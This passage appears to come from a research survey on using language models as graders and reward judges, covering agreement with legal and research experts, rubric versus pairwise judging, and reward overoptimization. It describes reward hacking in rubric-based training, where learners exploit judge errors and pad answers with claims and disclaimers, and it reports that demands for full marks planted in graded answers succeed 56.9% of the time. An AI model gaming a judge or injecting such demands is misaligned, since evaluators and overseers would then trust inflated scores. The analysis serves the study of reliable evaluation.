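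A similar correction is possible for BenGER. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three reviewers with a reliability of 0.63 has a reliability of 0.84. A fourth reviewer of the same quality should correlate with that average at about √(0.63 × 0.84), or 0.73. The model's 0.76 is a good result, but its lead over a human reviewer is much smaller than it appears in the table. The comparison can also favour the human experts, because one expert's correlation with an average will look too high if the average includes that expert's own scores. This may be the case in the Chinese study.

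A model judge can match experts' grades overall and still make the wrong decision about a particular candidate. In BenGER, the kappa for passing or failing was only 0.60. In a more extreme case, the Polish appeals-board exam, the model judge had the committee's criteria but still gave at least 85 points out of 100 to three judgments that the committee had failed. Three judgments are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that written criteria may not convey an expert's sense of which mistakes justify a failing grade.

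### How much of the judgement comes from the expert's notes

Model judges do much worse when they mark without expert material. Open models that graded German criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or a rubric gave grades that had almost no correlation with human graders' grades. GPT-5 did better under similar conditions, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 on criminal-law scripts and 0.58 on public-law scripts. Adding the sample solution and the grading scheme raised these to 0.60 and 0.91, and the scheme helped more than the solution.

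So the model's apparent judgement is partly the examiner's, written down in advance. The same material lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a later model, so improvement isn't guaranteed. The public-law result also seems to rest on only 16 scripts.

A larger American study had similar results. Cope and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four law-school finals. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a simple instruction. One professor regraded a question, and the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to Nagl, a review of the largest discrepancies found mistakes by both the professor and the model. This is a reason to use a model to check a professor's grading, even where it isn't good enough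 to replace the professor.

Experts can stay involved if a model judges the clear cases and leaves the rest to them. How much work this saves depends on the task. In one calculus exam, people had to mark about 70% of the items for the combined result to be as accurate as human marking alone.

A developer can also train a small model to imitate verdicts. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) describe a judge they built for their company. It turns the answer and the description of each rubric level into vectors, then gives each level a probability based on how well its description matches the answer, without writing any text. Because it can store the vectors for the rubric, each verdict takes about 28 milliseconds even when the rubric is very long.

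On new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, this judge chose the right level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a commercial judge. But it never came first on eight sets of human verdicts, and on HealthBench it was 4.8 points less accurate than Jev. A judge can therefore learn how one collection is marked without getting better at predicting what physicians or lawyers would decide. None of the judges Paramasivam and Rajkumar tested ranked the legal answers in JudgmentBench, a set marked by practising lawyers, in an order close to the lawyers' own.

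### Judging research that nobody has done yet

*TASTE* is a harder test, because a research proposal has no reference answer and experts often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one researcher, after discussion and with strong confidence, had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. The model being tested must pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

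The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst was right about 41% of the time. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. More reasoning seemed to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but it didn't consistently help the other models.

Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77%. They took scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one who set the answer, and checked which proposal scored higher. The 17-point gap between people and models probably reflects a real difference, but the researchers had up to an hour with a colleague for each group of five questions, while the models judged alone. The 77% also applies only to pairs that the researchers' selection had made easier, and it is far above the near-chance agreement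 they started with.

Some models predicted experts' preferences better when shown examples of earlier expert judgements, but others did not. One possible reason is that the models, judging by their explanations, often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model can predict a few more preferences that way without learning what makes a proposal good.

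### What sways a model judge

Part of the models' trouble with *TASTE* was that they judged how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, instead of whether the research was worth doing. Both the researchers and the models had been told not to focus on this. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, that question drove the models' choice in 42% of cases, judging by their explanations. Removing the question raised accuracy on 18 such pairs by 17 points. Models learn in training to check whether a text does what the user asked, which is useful in other tasks but interfered with their judgement here.

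The order of the answers also affects a model's judgement. Swapping the two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can show each pair in both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did. This cancels a consistent preference for the first position, but it doesn't correct poor judgement. The models most affected by order still tended to have the lowest scores after averaging.

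Model judges have other weaknesses when they score one answer at a time. Nagl cites studies in which they favoured long answers and gave the same answer different grades on different runs. Updating a judge model can also change how strictly it grades, in one case by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scores from before and after such an update would not be comparable, even if both versions ranked the answers in the same order.

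A model judge can also be swayed by instructions in the answer it is grading. In an experiment on rubric-based graders, adding a demand for full marks or something similar to the answer succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average. A human examiner would be more likely to deduct marks for such a demand.

Some of these faults lower the model's agreement with experts, so comparing their grades will reveal them. A preference for long answers may not lower agreement, because human graders have it too. If experts and the model both give long answers too much credit, the shared bias raises their agreement and makes the model look like a better stand-in than it is.

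### Agreeing with the majority

To test a model judge, a developer needs a right answer for each item. Where experts disagree, this is usually the majority's verdict or the average score, so the judge is graded on how well it predicts what most experts think. The experts' collective view is often the best guide available, but it can be wrong. In the example of the three attorneys, the majority was wrong on only 3% of items because the attorneys' mistakes were independent. If all three had learned the law from the same outdated textbook, they would make the same mistakes, and a judge that gave the correct verdict would be marked wrong.

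On some questions the minority isn't wrong either. A study of Thai bar-exam essays compared 26 model judges with three examiners. The examiners agreed fairly well where the grading regulation was explicit, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, but alpha over all the essays was only 0.36. Where the regulation gave no guidance, they split between two readings. According to Nagl, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible. The models did well when measured against the majority, but even if the exam board had consulted all 26, none would have applied the minority's reading to a candidate whose essay deserved a pass on it.

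A developer could instead accept any grade within the range that competent experts defend. Nagl cites an experiment in which researchers chose judges for matching a single forced label, and those judges performed up to 31% worse than they could have. An expert still has to separate defensible minority views from mistakes.

Agreement between model judges is even weaker evidence. A study that built a benchmark from Brazilian exams for magistrates checked its model judge only against other model judges. Their rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's W of 0.98, where 1 means that every judge gives the same order. The Spearman–Brown formula would treat such agreement as a sign of nearly perfect measurement, but it counts anything the judges share as quality, and models trained on similar text may also share biases. The comparison doesn't show whether a human examiner would have agreed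 with the judges, or whether that examiner would have been right.

When Han and Kim (2026), whom Nagl also cites, clarified rubrics without using any human verdicts, the model judges agreed more often with one another but no more often with human graders. A clearer rubric can lead every judge to the same wrong reading. Running one judge many times has the same limit, because a fault in the rubric will affect every run.

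Some checks on a judge don't depend on a vote. Nagl recommends giving the judge answers whose correct treatment is known in advance. An empty answer or a copy of the exam question should score close to zero. Padding shouldn't raise a score, and a paraphrase that keeps the legal content shouldn't change it. An invented court decision should earn no credit. The most telling test may be to delete the reason that a good answer's conclusion depends on. If the score stays the same, the judge wasn't marking the reasoning, even if every other judge gave the same score.

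## Criteria and comparisons tested on the same answers

Suppose a panel of lawyers ranks a set of legal memos twice, once by scoring each against a rubric and once by comparing them in pairs, and the two rankings differ. Deciding which ranking is better is hard, because the rubric defines a good memo as one that meets the listed criteria, while pairwise comparison defines it as one that lawyers prefer. Using either definition as the standard would settle the question in favor of the method it came from.

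*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), which collected both kinds of judgement from practising lawyers, describes three ways round this problem. Researchers can check which method makes raters agree more with one another, but raters may agree because they all respond to something superficial. They can use an outside indicator of quality, such as an answer key in maths, but law has few good ones. Even the outcome of a case is a poor guide, since the facts or the law can decide it regardless of how good the brief is. Finally, they can deliberately build answers that differ in quality and see which method puts them in the intended order. The study took this third approach, whose weakness is that raters may respond to a side effect of how the answers were built.

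### Three versions of the same legal work

The study's 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. They included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Some criteria deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

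Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on all six of these qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The researchers kept the levels close together so that the answers wouldn't be trivial to compare. In a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69 times in 100.

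The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each of the three levels and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so the panel used both methods on the same tasks and levels, but no individual lawyer judged a task both ways. Each answer had 50 versions, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text. With about 17 lawyers using each method on each task, the panel produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

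| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs of levels in the right order, after pooling | 57% | 91% |
| Individual judgements favouring the higher level (win rate) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlations are almost perfect for comparison and very low for the rubrics, while the win rates differ by only 12.7 points. Much of this contrast arises because the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task before calculating the correlations, using Bradley–Terry scores for the comparisons and averages for the rubrics. If 17 lawyers compare the same two levels, and each independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher one, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. If each lawyer's chance is 54.2%, the majority will choose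 it only about 64% of the time.

Ranking only three levels also exaggerates the difference. Without ties, Spearman's rho can then only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5, so a few such mistakes lower the average a lot. The pooled figures are relevant to a benchmark with many lawyers per task, but the win rate is a better guide to how reliable one lawyer's judgement is.

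Pooling judgements, like averaging the law professors' grades, does not remove errors the judgements share, such as those caused by a rubric that gives points for the wrong things.

### Making the weaker answer longer

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, and an excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. A judge with no legal knowledge could therefore have outperformed every lawyer in the study by always picking the longer answer. All eight model judges tested did better by comparing answers than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% of the time with the rubrics. These results are hard to interpret because the models may have recognised better legal work or simply preferred longer answers.

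To test the effect of length, the researchers took 300 pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged, replaced the weaker answer in each with a longer one written at the same lower level, and asked the same lawyers to judge the pairs again. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The lawyers preferred the excellent answers 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

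The researchers estimated the contribution of length with a simple model:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between 70.3 and 43.7, or 13.3 points, and Q is the remaining 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the advantage. The estimate is rough, and the share left for everything else could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

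According to the same model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the two answers were equally long, which is not far above the rubrics' win rate of 54.2%. This doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because the two figures come from different sets of answers and a longer answer may earn more rubric points too. But it leaves much less reason to believe that comparison is far better.

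Some of the preference for length may be justified, since a careful memo often needs more words to cover exceptions. When Claude wrote longer versions of the weaker answers, it may also have added useful analysis, or made them worse by padding them. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length, and only slightly more often, 65.7%, in the quarter with the largest.

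The time saved is also less impressive than it looks. Half of the comparisons took less than two minutes, but in half of the pairs one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other. Reading just the extra words at 250 words a minute would take more than two minutes. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers didn't have to read everything afresh, but they probably skimmed much of the text. *JUDGMENTBENCH* acknowledges that shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer may explain some of the saving.

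Comparing every pair of answers also stops being faster than scoring as the number of answers grows. At the median times, scoring 16 answers would take 76 minutes, while comparing every pair would take nearly four hours. Comparing them all with a single anchor would take about half an hour. None of these figures includes the time to write the rubrics. The lawyers spent a total of 242 hours on the study, which the researchers value at $48,500, counting law-firm lawyers at $1,000 an hour and the others at $125.

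### What the rubrics were measuring

The experts who wrote the BigLaw Bench rubrics did not design them to detect the six qualities in Claude's instructions. Even so, 67 of the 84 criteria the researchers sampled corresponded to at least one of the qualities, mostly completeness. An answer that took a clearer position or handled ambiguity better might therefore score only slightly higher.

When the researchers compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. An excellent answer scored higher than an intermediate one 14.1% of the time and lower 10.5% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* addresses a similar problem by adding criteria that separate strong answers, and rubrics refined this way might have done better here.

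Nagl objects that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. The researchers partly addressed this by generating answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. GPT-5.4 chose the better answer in 58% of these comparisons, compared with 45% when it used the rubrics. The researchers did not repeat this test with lawyers.

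Comparison had no such advantage on real exam scripts. Nagl reports that on the American law-school finals in *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 followed the professor's grades no better when it used the professor's rubric to compare scripts than when it used the rubric to score them. Scoring each part of the rubric separately didn't help either.

The two results are compatible. GPT-5 had the rubric in both conditions, so the law-exam study tested only the format of the judgement. The lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* could prefer an answer for reasons that weren't in any rubric. Comparison may therefore help most when the rubric leaves out something that matters.

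Using the professor's grade as the standard also favours grading with the professor's rubric. Eric Posner, one of the study's authors, argues in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that there is no objective grade and that most exams probably have "a distribution of reasonable grades". A detailed rubric makes a model follow one professor's approach more closely, but it also constrains judgement when a student gives a creative or unexpected answer.

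### Training on checklists or preferences

Another way to compare the two signals is to train models on each and see which improve more. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, using 130,000 instructions people had given to chatbots. They had smaller models write answers of varying quality to each instruction. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into a weighted checklist of yes-or-no requirements.

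The seven-billion-parameter learner wrote two answers to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each requirement, averaging 25 attempts, and a program helped to check requirements such as the use of a keyword. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement. They then used DPO to train the learner towards the answer with the higher weighted score. In other runs, either a reward model or Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist chose the preferred answers.

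| What chose the preferred answers | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork, a larger reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

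InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether answers meet the requirements of an instruction, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers them to another model's answers. Training with checklists was the only method that improved every score, including those on a fifth benchmark that mostly tests format. But the paper's title overstates the result, because training with the Skywork reward model produced higher scores on both preference tests. Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, or 4.4 after a correction for length. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites this study as evidence that checklists consistently outperform reward models, a claim the table doesn't support.

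Checklists did best on the tests that count how many requirements an answer meets, and the stronger reward model did best on the tests that compare answers. Which signal does better therefore depends partly on the choice of benchmark.

The clearest result is how much a checklist changed the same judge's scores. In one example, the task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, Qwen2.5-72B gave 100 points to both a good translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Scoring the answers with checklists took about four days on eight powerful GPUs.

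The reward models were nevertheless better at choosing the preferred answer on RewardBench, a standard test of such judgements. On its difficult chat questions, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklists 80.7%. On safety questions, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. As with the answer checkers that Huang and colleagues tested, accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how useful a judge would be in training.

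*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measures success more carefully. The researchers note that the rubric score is bound to rise when the rubric is the reward, so the rise doesn't show that the answers improved. They therefore had two judges from different model families mark the answers without seeing the rubric. Both gave higher scores to the models trained with rubrics than to those rewarded only for finding the right documents. The difference was small, for example 0.648 compared with 0.637 on one judge's scale.

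### Training on both signals

None of these experiments shows whether an expert's criteria or an expert's preferences make the better reward, because models wrote and applied the checklists. Data from *JUDGMENTBENCH* could help answer that question. The paper suggests training one reward model on the lawyers' rubric scores and another on their comparisons, then testing both on new tasks, but it does not report such an experiment.

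*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) trained one reward model on both comparisons and criteria scores. The researchers first adapted a language model using about 95,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as preferred, then trained it to predict scores on five criteria for the answers in 9,400 of those pairs. The scores were averages of marks from two other language models, so the result doesn't show what experts' scores would add to experts' preferences.

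*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses people's preferences between answers to train a judge that can score a single answer without comparing it with another. One model writes a rubric and another scores each answer with it. Both models earn a reward when the preferred answer gets the higher score.

### An order, a reason or a pass mark

Rubric scores always imply a preference, because the answer with the higher total wins. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference doesn't determine the rubric scores. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for the right final answer and another for the supporting reasoning. "A is better" could mean that A meets both criteria and B meets only the first. It could also mean that A meets only the first and B meets neither.

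The paper concludes that rubric labels are more useful for training with rubrics because they are richer. They do contain more information, but it can be the wrong information. The lawyers' rubric scores implied the intended preference less often than their direct comparisons did. Comparison is therefore the more promising method for ordering close answers when experts can't spell out the difference, as long as somebody checks that the experts aren't just choosing the longer answer.

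Someone who has failed an exam needs a reason, and a judge's preference for one answer over another doesn't provide one. Nagl notes that German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. A rubric can provide these, although a judge's overall impression of an answer may influence the marks on individual criteria.

Separate marks also make it easier to find out what went wrong. When GPT-5.4 applied the BigLaw Bench rubrics, better answers earned more points but also lost more.

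| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers came last because of the deductions. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, which the researchers could work out from marks they already had. In the comparisons, quality and length had almost always gone together, so the researchers had to generate new answers and collect 300 new judgements to separate them.

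A good ranking also doesn't determine who should pass. Nagl points out that if every grade is three points too high, the ranking is unchanged, but some candidates pass who should have failed. Comparisons alone don't set a pass mark, and a candidate's place in the ranking depends on the other candidates. A rubric gives each answer its own total, but somebody still has to decide what total is enough. Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that meets every requirement on its checklist. But they trained on weighted averages, so an answer that failed a requirement could still be preferred.

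A judge comparing answers can also assess each one separately. In a study by Salinas (2026), law professors chose which of two answers was better to teach from and could flag either as "harmful". A developer could use the choices to rank answers and withhold the reward from any answer a judge flagged. This wouldn't catch wrong answers that seemed harmless, so for training it would be better to ask judges whether they would accept each answer at all.

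## How training comes to reward the wrong thing

Equivalence checks, comparisons and rubrics all produce a score, and training can raise that score without improving the answers, or even while making them worse. This is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require intent.

Training with a rubric for the question about the Roman Republic could come to reward the wrong thing in three ways. The judge may misapply the rubric, for example by giving credit for explaining the soldiers' loyalty to an answer that only mentions soldiers and generals. The rubric may omit something, so that an answer isn't penalized for inventing a battle. Or the learner may come to write whatever it predicts the judge will reward, even when the user wants something else. A better judge makes fewer mistakes in applying a rubric, but it still follows the rubric when the rubric is incomplete.

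### Over-optimizing a reward model

Researchers first measured this problem in reward models. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the initial model. They asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written references. A little drift improved the summaries. With more drift, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

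Tracing such a curve with human judges takes a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of the 100,000 pairs of answers it labelled. They then optimized answers against the small models and tracked how the large model scored them.

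They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the learner writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Either way, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the learner's original ones. The constant α gives the early rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and is back where it started when d is 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 answers per question and the return to zero at about 24 million. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then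 predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Part of the explanation is ordinary noise. A reward model's score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for errors. If quality X and error Z are independent and follow bell curves, the real share of any gain in score is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and the noise in the reward model's scores have equal variances, half of the gain in score is real. Such noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores even beyond the point where length helps. Length may also have correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding makes an answer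 longer but not more informative.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak true score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The widely used drift penalty didn't change the true score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They expected collecting fresh comparisons as the learner changes to help more. By their formula, k rounds of this would add βd · log k to the final score, but they didn't test it.

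Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

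More recent work puts a limit on what extra comparisons can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true improvement is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among the answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given question. If p is 1 and K doesn't limit the improvement, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum improvement by only 37%. The formula also suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of M, because a larger K risks over-optimization and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

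They tested this range of M by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. The best true score grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted nearly as well in some tests. They haven't tested the result with human preferences. They also haven't tested it by training a learner, since they only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

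Developers can also combine several reward models, so that an answer has to score well on all or most of them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, perhaps because the models share some mistakes.

### Credit for what the answer doesn't contain

A rubric makes the grading criteria explicit, so it should leave a judge less room to reward the wrong thing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much room remains. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric.

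In each field they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong and much more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the answers, but its scores were never used as rewards. Because the training judge and the panel scored the same answers to the same questions with the same rubrics, any gap between their scores came from how they applied the criteria.

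Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model.

| Judge and field | Agrees with the panel | Accepts what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
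| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so they are shares of all verdicts, unlike the error rates f and n used earlier for answer checkers. If the panel accepted 30% of the criteria in medicine, for example, GPT-4o-mini would have accepted about 15% of the criteria the panel rejected (10.3/70) and rejected about 23% of those the panel accepted (6.8/30).

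Random errors of this size would mostly slow training down. To find out whether the learner was exploiting them, Mahmoud and colleagues had it answer the same 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those the judge accepted now but had not accepted 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

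If the learner gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. This estimate is cautious because it counts only unanimous rejections.

| Judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the learner's apparent new successes. The judge's reward was still rising, but the panel's had levelled off at about 0.38 by step 250 and was down to 0.36 at step 450. Scores on HealthBench, the medical test with physicians' criteria, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Exploitation rose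 by the same amount, about 25 points, when models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weak judge, so a larger learner didn't solve the problem.

Chance may explain part of the increase. Answers vary from one test to the next, so some criteria gain credit without any real improvement, and these make up a larger share of the new credits once real progress slows. But chance wouldn't explain the decline on HealthBench.

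The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to explain why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and had a smaller model sort the explanations. The examples here are illustrative.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full credit when an answer meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the right scan and the reason for it, and the answer only names the scan |
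| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer gives the right starting dose, and the judge assumes it has explained that this is only part of the total |
| Accepts a related idea or the same general topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks why soldiers were loyal to their generals, and the answer says that the generals had large armies |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. So some of the errors probably come from how people and models write criteria. Splitting a two-part criterion into two criteria would make partial credit harder to get by mistake, and a judge that had to quote the sentence meeting each criterion would be less likely to fill in what the answer left out.

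A stronger judge clearly helped, but it's less clear how much exploitation remained. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini about 75. The strong judge was about as close to the experts as the panel members were, so some of the new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

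Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a learner is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a model judge to reproduce reward hacking and identify when it began. They compared how easily a learner discovers each bias and how much it can exploit that bias. They also experimented with an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in the training logs.

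### Knowing when to stop

With the weak judge, stopping partway through would have produced a better model. But the judge's reward gave no sign of this, and consulting the panel at every checkpoint means running three of the most expensive models available. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the learner writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same learner with and without the rubric:

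Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question, rubric)]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, Δ is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable when the learner can't see the rubric. As the learner comes to write as if it could see the rubric, Δ rises towards 0.

The learner can serve as its own standard because it answers much better when it can see the rubric. With the rubric, even the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel on the medical questions, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without it. The answers written with the rubric stayed good during training, so a smaller gap meant that the ordinary answers were getting closer to good ones.

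In all four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, Δ peaked midway and then levelled off or fell. Stopping at that peak had a modest benefit. In medical runs with learners of three sizes, it lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the judge's reward.

The gap also doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete, because it measures only how well the learner has absorbed that rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving to the end of training, so it would not have shown that the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

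### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults of that kind by comparing answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without them. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

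| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with a stronger judge reduced the fall in the overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

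The proposed cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. A language model classified 12,956 criteria. Those that reward including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be free of errors or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in criteria for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer.

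This imbalance is hard to avoid because a doctor can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false, irrelevant or overconfident statement a bad one might contain. The learner can therefore raise its score by adding claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, going from ten claims to thirty adds two errors, but the longer answer is likely to meet more criteria. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

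The measurements fit this account. When the researchers compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of criteria met.

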